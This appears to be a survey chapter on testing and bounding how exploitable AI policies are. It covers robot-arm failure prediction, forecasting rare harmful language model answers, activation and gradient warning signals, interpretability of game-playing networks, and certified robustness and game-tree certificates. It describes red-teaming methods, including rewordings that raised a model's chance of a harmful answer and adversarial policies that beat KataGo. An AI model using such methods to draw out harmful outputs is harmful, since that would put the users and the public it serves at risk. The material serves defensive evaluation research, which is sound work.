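Testing a physical robot in many conditions is slow. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predicted how two policies for a robot arm would perform under twelve changes to their surroundings, including coloured lighting, a different table height and a person standing nearby. Under normal conditions, both policies grasped the right object about 65% of the time.

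For each change, the researchers used an image generator to edit 100 photographs taken at the start of ordinary episodes. They measured how far each edited image was from the most similar training images in the policy's own internal representation. They flagged images beyond a threshold distance as anomalous, setting the threshold so that about 35% of ordinary images were flagged, to match the normal failure rate. The predicted success rate was the share of edited images not flagged.

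They checked the predictions with over 500 trials on the real robot, at least 20 for each combination of policy and change. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual results were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In one case, the method correctly predicted that changing the table height would matter more than having a person nearby. The height change cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. Majumdar and colleagues say that an error of 0.19 is roughly within the noise of 20 trials. But noise alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.09, so the predictions for the second policy were probably less accurate than they suggest.

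The method can only test changes that the tester thinks of and a camera can see, so it would miss a heavier object that looks the same. Applying the method to adversarial opponents would be even harder, because the tester would have to imagine their strange behaviour first, and a photograph from the start of an episode doesn't show what an opponent does later.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

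Developers of language models have a similar problem because they can test only a tiny fraction of the queries that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how bad the worst query in a much larger deployment will be. They measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each test query, then extrapolate from how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

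In their model of the tail, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has $p = e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has $p = e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. This halves $-\ln p$, so the forecast is $e^{-2}$, or 14%, for 10,000 queries and $e^{-1}$, or 37%, for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest test queries.

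Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues warn that real adversaries may adapt.

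*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of harmful answers by sampling from a deliberately weakened version of the model, much as Uesato's group used earlier versions of the victim. The method shifts the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then corrects for the shift with importance sampling. Its estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer.

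In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They tested this on events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates from a small model were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They warn that the copy may learn only the easiest ways to fail, which makes the estimates unstable.

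An estimate of zero can also just mean that the search found nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens when importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid training an altered model by giving more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. In a game, this would mean saving positions that seem to be heading towards a failure and playing on from each several times.

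### When an opponent chooses the conditions

A failure rate is an average over conditions that the tester has chosen, but an opponent can choose different ones. Let $D(\sigma)$ be the probability that the test uses opponent $\sigma$, and $f(\sigma)$ the probability that the victim loses to it. The failure rate and the worst case are

$$p = \sum_\sigma D(\sigma)f(\sigma) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\sigma f(\sigma)$$

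Two victims can have the same failure rate on a test but differ in how often an adversary can beat them. Suppose the test picks from a million openings with equal probability. If one victim always loses after one of them and never after the others, its failure rate is one in a million, but an opponent who knows that opening can win every game. If the other victim loses one game in a million after every opening, because of random noise in its own moves, its failure rate is the same, but an opponent gains nothing by choosing an opening.

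Uesato and colleagues show that the quickest way to make a victim fail is to repeat the single condition with the highest probability of failure. In their experiments, the median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes from random poses, once in 33 from the pose the predictor rated riskiest out of 10,000, and about once in 11 from the pose it rated riskiest out of 100,000.

Language models can be just as sensitive to the choice of conditions. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful queries in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For one query about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording. The lower figure is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but 19% is easy to check.

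A failure rate does limit the worst case if every opponent appears often enough in the test. No term in the sum for $p$ can exceed the total, so

$$f(\sigma) \le \frac{p}{D(\sigma)}$$

If a test uses 50 opponents equally often and the victim's overall failure rate is at most 0.1%, no single opponent can beat it more than 5% of the time. But if an exploit needs 20 exact moves, with ten options for each, an opponent who moves at random would play it about once in $10^{20}$ games. The same calculation then gives no useful limit on how often an opponent who plays the exploit deliberately would win. Extrapolation wouldn't help much either, since Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

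## Do the policy's activations, gradients or value errors give a warning?

A developer who owns the victim policy can record its network's activations at each step, measure how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input, and compare its predictions of who will win with the actual results. These measurements take little computing, and most need only ordinary games, but each is at best a proxy for exploitability.

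### Unusual activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Gleave and colleagues recorded them to find out how their adversaries affected the humanoid and ant victims. They took 128 activations per time step from one victim in each game, over 20,000 time steps against each opponent.

They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from games against one ordinary opponent. The model treats the data as 20 overlapping clouds of points and gives any set of activations $x$ a density

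$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, N(x;\, m_k, C_k)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of cloud $k$, $m_k$ is its centre, $C_k$ describes its shape, and $N$ is the bell-shaped normal density. Activations like those in the recorded games get a high density, and activations far from every cloud get a low one.

The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent, but those produced by a randomly moving opponent were only slightly more likely. Other ordinary opponents produced activations almost as likely as those from new games against the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those produced by the random opponent.

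So the density shows that an opponent is unfamiliar, but not that it is dangerous. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner's activations are almost equally unusual against the random opponent and the adversary, but the random opponent almost never wins and the adversary usually does. In Sumo Humans, an alarm sensitive enough to flag the random opponent would also flag ordinary ones.

The experiment also compared different opponents of the same victim, but estimating vulnerability requires comparing victims. Gleave's group didn't test whether victims with more easily disturbed activations are easier to beat. Majumdar and colleagues got useful predictions from a similar measure, but their robot arm tended to fail when its camera images were unfamiliar, whereas the humanoids mostly coped with unfamiliar opponents unless someone had trained the opponent to beat them.

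Before deployment, a developer could run the victim against a random opponent and would probably see unusual activations, but a sound policy might well show them too. The density model makes more sense as an alarm during play, when the victim could switch to a cautious fallback. That might limit the damage from an attack, but the developer still wouldn't know beforehand how bad an attack could be.

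### Hiding the opponent from the victim

Gleave's group blindfolded the victims to check whether the adversaries won by confusing them or by physically getting in the way. They replaced the opponent's observed position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game and changed nothing else. In You Shall Not Pass, the blindfolded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, which showed that the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed. But blindfolding also made the runner weaker against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, up from 47%.

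An ideal reasoner would never do worse with extra information, because it could ignore the information. The runner does much worse when it can see the adversary, which is clear evidence of a defect. But finding the defect this way required the adversary. With only the ordinary blocker, the tester would have seen that the runner uses its view of the opponent and benefits from it, as any good runner should.

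The 99% figure also doesn't show that the blindfolded runner is safe, because that adversary hadn't trained against it. The blindfolded runner already loses 78% of games to the ordinary blocker, so its worst case is at least that bad, which is hardly better than the 86% that the sighted runner loses to its adversary. When Gleave's group attacked runners that had trained further against the first adversary, the new adversaries tripped them by lying on the ground, which a blindfold presumably wouldn't prevent.

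### Sensitivity to small changes

Much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns tiny changes to a network's input, such as altering the pixels of a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, propose a way to detect when someone has tampered with a policy's observations like this. Let $a^*$ be the action the policy prefers in the observed state $s$, and let

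$$J(s) = -\ln \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

so that $J$ is small when the policy is confident. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ in a direction that increases $J$, with $a^*$ held fixed, and compares the result with a straight-line prediction from the gradient:

$$L(s) = J(s+\eta) - \left[J(s) + \nabla J(s)\cdot\eta\right]$$

Suppose the straight line predicts that $J$ will rise from 0.10 to 0.30. If $J$ reaches only 0.25, $L$ is −0.05 and the surface curves downwards. If $J$ reaches 0.31, $L$ is 0.01 and the surface curves slightly upwards.

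An attacker looks for a nearby observation that makes the policy confident in a wrong action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen model this as minimizing $J + D$, where $J$ is now computed for the wrong action and $D$ penalizes moving away from the true state. At a minimum, $J + D$ can't curve downwards in any direction, so if $D$ curves upwards by at most $c$, $J$ can curve downwards by at most $c$. Ordinary observations don't come from such a search, so $J$ can curve downwards by more than $c$ at those observations.

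The tester records the mean and standard deviation of $L$ over an ordinary run, then flags any state that is too many standard deviations from the mean. Each check needs one gradient and two forward passes through the policy. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report that the method remained effective in Atari games against attacks designed to evade it.

The argument doesn't apply to an adversarial policy, because the runner receives an accurate observation of a blocker lying on the ground, not one that an attacker found by searching near another observation. Even for tampered observations, the method only detects an attack in progress. A tester could average the curvature over ordinary games and use it as a vulnerability score, but the detection results don't show that this score would predict vulnerability.

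### Scores based on the steepest gradient

Other methods try to score the network itself. Suppose a network rates its best action above the next best by a margin $g$, and the gradient of that margin never exceeds $K$ in size nearby. An input change must then be at least $g/K$ in size to alter the choice. With $g = 2$ and $K = 4$, any change smaller than 0.5 leaves the choice the same. $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant, and it is hard to compute exactly for a large network. CLEVER, a robustness score developed for image classifiers, estimates it from gradients at many random points around the input.

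If the true maximum is 20 and the samples suggest 4, the estimated safe distance is 0.5, but the guaranteed one is only 0.1. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He shows that CLEVER overestimates robustness when a network masks its gradients, meaning that harmful changes exist but the gradients don't help find them.

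A network that rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1 is a simple example. Its output is constant except for jumps at the rounding points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The score computed from sampled gradients would therefore be infinite, even though a change of less than 0.1 could flip the decision.

In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that the method avoids some kinds of masking because it uses the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, and samples widely enough that it is likely to escape a small flat region. The paper acknowledges that layers which round the input remain a concern. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes the usual way to check for masking, which is to design a stronger attack and see whether it succeeds. Having to do this removes most of the benefit of a score that takes little compute.

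### Why an opponent's movements are different

Even a perfect score for small changes could be of little use for predicting how a policy handles an adversarial opponent, because an opponent can make large changes. When the blocker lies down, nearly all of its joints move far from the positions the runner normally observes. A network can respond smoothly to every ordinary posture and still respond badly to a prone one. Guaranteeing the same action for every posture a blocker could take would require a $K$ so small that the runner would hardly react to the blocker at all.

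The score can also be too pessimistic. The runner might be very sensitive to errors in its own joint readings, which the blocker can't falsify. A tester could restrict the calculation to inputs that the opponent controls, but it would still measure only the effect of small changes. An opponent also acts over many time steps, so it can unbalance the runner gradually even if each action has little effect. In Go, there are no small changes to measure, because two different boards differ by at least a whole stone.

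A policy that resists one kind of small change may not even resist others. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) recounts evidence that policies trained to resist small adversarial changes are harmed by changes in similar, and sometimes identical, directions to those that harm ordinary policies.

Gleave's group suggested the number of inputs that the opponent controls as a simpler proxy. In sumo, this is 24 position values for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. But ants are also more stable than humanoids, and two bodies are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

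### Errors in the value network

A value network's errors are more directly connected to exploitability, because a program that rates a losing position as winning may choose moves that lead to it. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) tested this connection in three games small enough for exact calculation: Leduc poker, a card game called goofspiel and a bidding game called oshi-zumo.

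Their program ran a version of CFR+ on the first few rounds and used a value network for the rest. To train the network, they assigned random strategies to the early rounds, solved the remaining game almost exactly, and used the resulting values as targets. They saved the network after every pass through the training data, computed a strategy with each saved copy, and measured how exploitable that strategy was.

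Exploitability correlated strongly with both the average and the largest error the network made on positions held out from training. With a network that returned the same value for every input, exploitability was 0.5 in goofspiel, 0.7 in oshi-zumo and 0.2 in Leduc poker. Good networks brought it below 0.01, about as low as CFR+ achieved on the full game, long before their error stopped falling.

This is the best evidence that any internal signal tracks exploitability, but it comes from favourable conditions. Kovařík's group knew the correct values because they could solve the later rounds, which nobody can do for Go or simulated humanoids. They also compared copies saved during the same training runs, from nearly untrained to fully trained, so the correlation partly reflects training improving both value accuracy and resistance to exploitation. It is harder to tell which of several finished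 policies is safer, which is what a developer usually wants to know. Their program also used its value network to choose moves, whereas the humanoids' policy networks act without one.

A low average error, like a low failure rate, can also hide large errors in the positions an opponent would choose. Another of Kovařík's experiments left out of training every position with one particular public history (the events both players had seen), then tested the network on those positions. In oshi-zumo and Leduc poker, the largest errors stayed around 0.1. In goofspiel, which had only nine such histories at that stage, the largest error reached 2.6. A test on positions like those in training would not have revealed this, and self-play similarly leaves out whole kinds of positions.

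KataGo's losses show that a policy's own value estimates can mislead when nobody knows the correct values to check them against. In the cyclic attack, according to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high for many moves after it has irreversibly lost. They also describe a second attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. In one such game, it put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24.

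That figure may have been accurate, since the adversary had played poorly up to then and a sound player would have won from KataGo's position. Either way, a tester who watched only KataGo's confidence would have seen nothing wrong. Comparing its predictions with final results exposes the error, but only in games that contain the trap, which is rare in ordinary play.

### Mapping thinly covered regions

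If a policy is weakest in the situations where it has the least experience, its activations might reveal those situations. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues tried this in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2024), using policies for CyberStrike, a game in which an agent controls four hackers trying to break into a defended computer network.

Bissey and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play, with 5% of actions chosen at random, and plotted the activations of the policy's last hidden layer on a two-dimensional map. They then altered one entry in the agent's observation at a given step, let the game continue, and counted how many defending computers survived. Altering observations in a dense part of the map rarely changed the outcome, while altering them in sparser parts more often helped the defenders. They suggest that the policy had probably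 trained less in the sparse regions.

Timing could also explain the map. It runs from the first steps of the game in one corner to the last steps in the opposite corner, so sparse and dense regions also differ in when they occur. Altering the most influential entry tended to backfire in the first two steps and did the most damage in the middle of the game, so timing mattered on its own. The attacks also gave the agent false information, which an opponent limited to legal moves can't do.

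The sparse regions could still be better starting points for a search like MADRID's, and the search would check whether the victim plays badly there. But the map leaves out regions that no recorded game reached.

### Reading the network's reasoning

Filan and Gleave hoped that interpretability would eventually give some assurance before deployment. In chess, researchers have already used it to find mistakes without an adversary. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, which passes each position through 15 layers before choosing a move. To see what the network would play if it stopped early, they removed the later layers' contributions and sent the activations straight to the part that outputs moves.

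Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the finished network did not. In 45.6% of them, the winning line ended in checkmate. The correct move was usually a check or a capture, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. The late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

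Leela's network also has an output that predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. A tester could therefore look for disagreements between the two outputs by trying every legal move, without an opponent or a stronger program.

But the tester needs to know how many disagreements are real mistakes. Suppose the network chooses badly in 1% of positions, and the outputs disagree in 97% of those and in 10% of the others. Then about 0.97% of all positions are mistakes with a disagreement and 9.9% are false alarms, so only about one disagreement in 11 is a mistake. The tester would have to check the disagreements some other way.

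Many of these mistakes would also be hard to exploit, because they are missed wins that the opponent must first allow. Leela also normally searches ahead, which can correct the mistake. The comparison fails if both outputs are wrong in the same way. KataGo plays into the cyclic trap while predicting that it will win, so its outputs may agree throughout.

A network may not use every fact that can be read from its activations. Researchers often read these facts with probes, which are small models trained to predict a particular fact from the activations. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used probes to find information about the opponent's future moves, even where changing the activations gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it. Similarly, a probe might detect a threat to a group of stones from a Go network's activations, and the program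 might still fail to defend the group.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) summarises earlier work that found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, along with some new ones that people could learn from it. The paper aims to trace whole computations from the position to the move, which would be more useful for testing than finding concepts, because a tester could look for the step that fails. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which examines how Leela Zero reads long running captures called ladders, notes that little is known about what networks learn when they train to predict the result of a search.

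Explanations of the cyclic attack came only after the attack had been found. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* reports editing positions that KataGo misjudged. The error disappeared when the surrounding stones were no longer connected in a ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. This ties the error to a specific pattern, but the commenter already had the adversary's games to work from. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers behind the attack likewise said they planned to study the network's internals to understand a failure they had already found.

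### Adversaries that read the victim's activations

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) gives more direct evidence that a victim's internals help an opponent beat it. Casper, Killian and colleagues trained adversaries against 20 policies for simulated football. Some adversaries observed only the game. Others also received, at every step, the victim's action probabilities together with its estimate of who was winning, its final-layer activations, or all three.

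All the adversaries with extra information did better than the ordinary ones. The two types that received activations did best, and after 5 million time steps they did as well as the ordinary adversaries after 50 million. They also performed better at the end of training, so the ordinary attack's results had understated how badly these victims could lose.

These adversaries still require training, so they don't answer Filan's question, but they could reduce the training needed by a factor of ten. Developers can use this method more easily than most attackers because they have the victim's network. The losses are also legitimate lower bounds in this game. Both players observe the same state, and the victim's activations depend only on that state, so an opponent with a copy of the network could compute them. In poker, the activations would depend on the victim's hidden cards, so an adversary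 that read them would be cheating.

The result doesn't show that activations can predict how vulnerable a policy is, because knowing what an opponent is about to do helps against a strong player as well as a weak one. Casper and colleagues measured how much the information helped an adversary learn. They did not try to predict from the activations alone which of the 20 victims would lose most heavily.

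## Can a limit on the worst case be proved?

Most of the methods so far give lower bounds on exploitability or proxies for it. Only an upper bound can show that a policy is safe, and it requires a proof that covers every opponent in $\Sigma$.

Two existing kinds of proof might help. Some prove a limit on how much reward a policy can lose when someone slightly alters its observations. They work for neural networks, but an adversarial opponent doesn't attack in this way. Others prove a limit on how much a strategy can lose against any legal opponent, but so far they have worked only for fairly small games.

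### Smoothing a policy with noise

Sensitivity scores such as CLEVER only estimate how quickly a network's output can change. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019, gets a guaranteed limit by adding noise. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common answer. A slight change to the image leaves the noisy copies statistically similar, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

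Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this idea to policies that use Q-values, which are a network's estimates of the total reward that each action will bring. They assume an attacker who can alter every observation by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The smoothed policy chooses an action in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the observation and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in them.
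2. Average each action's Q-value over the noisy copies.
3. Take the action with the highest average.

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. The chosen action then stays the same for any alteration smaller than the certified radius

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

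Here $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile of the normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it back. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.84$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, the radius is about 0.05.

Raising $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $q_1$ and $q_2$, but the added noise also reduces the difference between them, so the best setting depends on the game. Wu and colleagues tested noise levels up to 1.0 in Freeway, an Atari game where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In Pong, another Atari game, most policies needed a level between 0.01 and 0.03. With the same $q_1$ and $q_2$ as above, a level of 0.03 gives a radius of only 0.015. The radius in Pong also rose and fell in a regular pattern during play, so the policies were easier to disturb at some moments than others.

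The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the policy with the noise and averaging, even if it plays worse that way.

### From single actions to total reward

Knowing that an action won't change is less useful than knowing how much reward the policy could lose over a whole episode. Wu and colleagues also prove bounds on total reward. For the simplest one, the policy adds fresh noise to each observation as it plays. The noise limits how quickly the average reward can change, so an attacker who alters $H$ observations can lower it by at most

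$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible total rewards. Suppose these are 1 and −1, the noise is 0.1, and the attacker can alter each of 100 observations by 0.01. The formula gives a possible loss of about 1.6. Even a policy that always wins when nobody interferes would have a guaranteed average of only −0.6.

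Bounding the median reward gives a better result. Under attack, the median is at least as high as a lower percentile of the rewards without an attack, namely

$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

With the same numbers, $p'$ is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%, so if the noisy policy wins more than 84% of its games without an attack, it is guaranteed to win at least half of them under attack. If the game had 10,000 observations instead of 100, $p'$ would be $\Phi(-10)$, which is so small that no realistic number of test games could establish the guarantee.

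For deterministic environments, Wu and colleagues also search through the outcomes an attacker could cause. At each state, they work out which actions the smoothed policy could choose under an alteration of size $\varepsilon$. They then follow every branch and take the lowest total reward as the guarantee. The number of branches can grow very quickly, and in Pong this method gave a nonzero guarantee only for small attacks and low noise.

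In tests on policies from nine training methods, no attack pushed the reward below its guaranteed level. The guarantee from the branching search often equaled the reward the policy earned under attack, so it couldn't have been any higher. Some policies did equally well under attack but had very different guarantees, so a tester who only ran attacks could not have told them apart.

### Attackers who adapt

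According to *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), CROP's guarantees cover only attackers who don't adapt to what happens during the episode. For instance, the bounds on the average and the median assume that the attacker chose all the alterations before seeing any of the noise. A real attacker could watch the game and choose each alteration based on what has happened so far.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi solved this problem in 2021 with a method called policy smoothing. They limit the total size of the alterations over the whole episode to a budget $B$. The analysis then reduces the adaptive attack to a simpler one that spends the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. If the policy earns at least some reward $g$ with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it still earns at least $g$ under attack with probability at least

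$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose rewards are never negative, and without an attack the noisy policy earns at least 100 in 97.7% of episodes and at least 200 in 84.1%. If the budget equals $\sigma$, an attacker cannot push these figures below 84.1% and 50%. The average reward under attack is then at least 100 × 0.841 + 100 × 0.5, or about 134.

This calculation loses information because it counts a reward of 199 as if it were 100. Mu and colleagues avoid this by limiting how much an attack can change the probabilities of different episodes. They then look for the change within that limit that gives the lowest average reward. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably.

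Each of their guarantees used 10,000 noisy episodes and held with 99% confidence. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Freeway, their guarantees were higher than those from policy smoothing when the attacker had a large budget. The advantage shrank as the noise increased. The method also extends to attackers who replace a limited number of the policy's actions instead of altering what it observes.

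### Proofs that track ranges of values

Calculating ranges of values can also prove a bound, without adding any noise. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, illustrate this with a tiny example. The state is a number that starts at 1, and the policy's action equals the number it observes. At each step, the reward is the state plus the action. The next state is the same sum plus random noise that averages zero. If nobody interferes, two steps earn 2 + 4 = 6 on average.

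Now let an attacker shift each observation by up to 0.5. The first action must be between 0.5 and 1.5, so the second state is between 1.5 and 2.5. The policy's second observation and second action are then both between 1 and 3. The lowest possible total is (1 + 0.5) + (1.5 + 1) = 4. These ranges prove that no attacker can push the average reward below 4.

Computer scientists call this technique abstract interpretation. Yang and colleagues use it in CAROL, a training method for policies that control simulated robots. The calculation needs equations for the environment. CAROL doesn't assume these are available, so it trains a second network to predict the next state and widens the ranges to allow for that network's errors. It also trains the policy to have a good guarantee. When Yang and colleagues applied the same calculation to policies trained with other methods, the guarantees were worse.

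The guarantees cover only very small attacks and very short episodes. CAROL trained its policies against alterations of 0.05 or 0.075 to each number in the observation, but its proofs covered alterations of only up to 1/255, or about 0.004. Even for alterations that small, CAROL could not give a good guarantee for Ant, a four-legged robot, once the horizon reached ten steps, or for HalfCheetah, a two-legged one, once it reached 20. A standard episode for these robots lasts up to 1,000 steps.

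The policies may be much safer than the proofs could show. When Yang and colleagues attacked the Ant policy with alterations of 0.05, about 13 times as large as the proof covered, its average reward over full episodes fell only from 5,697 to 5,362. Another attack might do more damage, but failing to prove a limit isn't evidence of a weakness.

The ranges widen partly because they don't capture how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a robot starts somewhere between −1 and 1 and always moves by exactly the amount that takes it to 0. A simple range calculation treats the position and the movement as unrelated, so it puts the next position between −2 and 2. After ten steps, the range runs from −1,024 to 1,024, although the robot has been at 0 since the first step. For the final proofs, CAROL uses CROWN, a slower method that tracks some of these relationships, but the ranges still widen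 over time.

Errors in the learned model also build up. In the experiments, the model's error stays within the chosen limit with 90% probability at each step, so the probability that it does so for ten steps in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The theorem behind CAROL subtracts a correction for this that grows with the horizon.

### Why these proofs don't cover an opponent

An opponent's movements are too large for these proofs, as they are for sensitivity scores. Suppose a blocker in You Shall Not Pass lies down and changes each position value the runner observes by 0.5. That is over 120 times the change CAROL's proofs allowed. A humanoid has 24 such values, so the total distance is 0.5 × √24, or about 2.4, almost 50 times the 0.05 radius in the smoothing example. The exact ratios depend on the units, but the blocker's movement would be far outside either limit.

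A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because these proofs assume that the attacker changes only what the policy observes. As Yang and colleagues point out, the true state of the environment stays the same. An opponent changes the true state. The runner observes the blocker accurately, but the blocker can move to where it trips the runner. A proof about false observations doesn't limit how much harm this can do.

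The version of *ReCePS* that covers replaced actions comes closer, because the same mathematics could in principle apply to the opponent's actions, starting from a familiar opponent that moves partly at random. It would then prove a limit on the victim's loss against any opponent that differs from the familiar one in only a few moves. That might be useful for a slightly unusual opponent, but it would not cover a blocker that lies on the ground, which differs from ordinary blockers at almost every step.

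### Certificates for games

In a game with known rules, a tester can prove a limit that covers every legal opponent. The most direct way is to calculate an exact best response, but that means visiting the whole game tree. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows how to get a guarantee from only part of the tree.

For a fixed victim, the tester expands part of the game tree and treats every point where the expansion stops as the end of the game. At these points, the opponent receives the best payoff it could possibly get. The tester then calculates the opponent's best response in this smaller tree. The value of that response is an upper limit on what any opponent can achieve in the real game, because continuing from a stopping point never yields more than the assumed payoff.

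Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and play enters the unexpanded part with probability at most 0.01 whatever the opponent does. The calculation gives the victim −1 every time this happens. The true payoff could be as high as 1, so the calculation understates the victim's worst-case payoff by at most 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If it gives a worst-case payoff of −0.10, the true one is between −0.10 and −0.08, and in a symmetric game the victim's exploitability is between 0.08 and 0.10.

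The victim's own choices, or chance events, have to keep the probability of entering the unexpanded part low, and this is harder in a long game. A neural network usually gives every legal move some probability. If the tester leaves out moves that the victim plays a combined 1% of the time at each turn, the chance of entering the unexpanded part is 9.6% after ten turns, which could add 0.19 to the bound, and 39% after 50 turns, which could add 0.79. Making the victim always play its most probable move avoids this, but in a game like poker it would also make the victim predictable.

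If the opponent can always steer into the unexpanded part, the calculation gives a limit of −1, which was already known. A partial tree is therefore useless for most of a game of Go, because the opponent can nearly always keep the game going beyond the depth the tester has expanded, and nobody has proved who wins from there. A value network's estimate can't replace a proof, since KataGo's estimates are badly wrong in the positions that the cyclic attack leads to.

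### How much of the tree a certificate needs

Zhang and Sandholm's program searches for an equilibrium and its certificate together, rather than starting with a fixed victim. It begins with only the root of the game tree and solves the game twice, once assuming that player 1 gets the best possible payoff wherever the tree is unexpanded, and once assuming the same for player 2. It then expands the points that play would reach if each player used the strategy from its own optimistic solution. It repeats these steps until play no longer reaches any unexpanded points, and the result is an exact equilibrium.

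Tests of the program used Goofspiel, in which players bid for prizes with numbered cards, and Leduc poker, each in three versions with different numbers of cards. The table shows the share of the game tree that the certificate contained.

| Game | Nodes in the largest version | Share expanded, from smallest to largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel with open bids, second player bids last | 2.0 million | 12.3%, 4.7%, 1.1% |
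| Goofspiel with hidden bids | 2.0 million | 27.5%, 20.5%, 13.3% |
| The same, with prizes in random order | 8.5 million | 29.0%, 24.1%, 21.7% |
| Leduc poker with unlimited raises | 3.6 million | 13.3%, 11.7%, 9.4% |

Leduc poker with unlimited raises has an infinite game tree, so its figures count only the part with at most 12 raises in a row. The program never had to search beyond that part, so it solved the infinite game exactly with a finite certificate.

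The share falls as the games grow, but the number of expanded nodes still rises. Even 1% of no-limit hold'em is about $10^{158}$ decision points. The share was also low because the program could choose strategies that avoid most of the tree. A tester has to certify whatever strategy the victim plays, and a network that gives every legal move some probability reaches far more of the tree. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest certificate for a given strategy.

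Hidden information makes small certificates harder to get. In a game with $N$ possible endings and no hidden information or chance events, a certificate may need only about $\sqrt{N}$ nodes, which is roughly a thousand for a game with a million endings. Zhang and Sandholm show that hidden information can remove this advantage. Their example is many rounds of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. After each round, only the second player learns what the other chose. They prove that any certificate with a small error for this game must contain almost the whole game tree.

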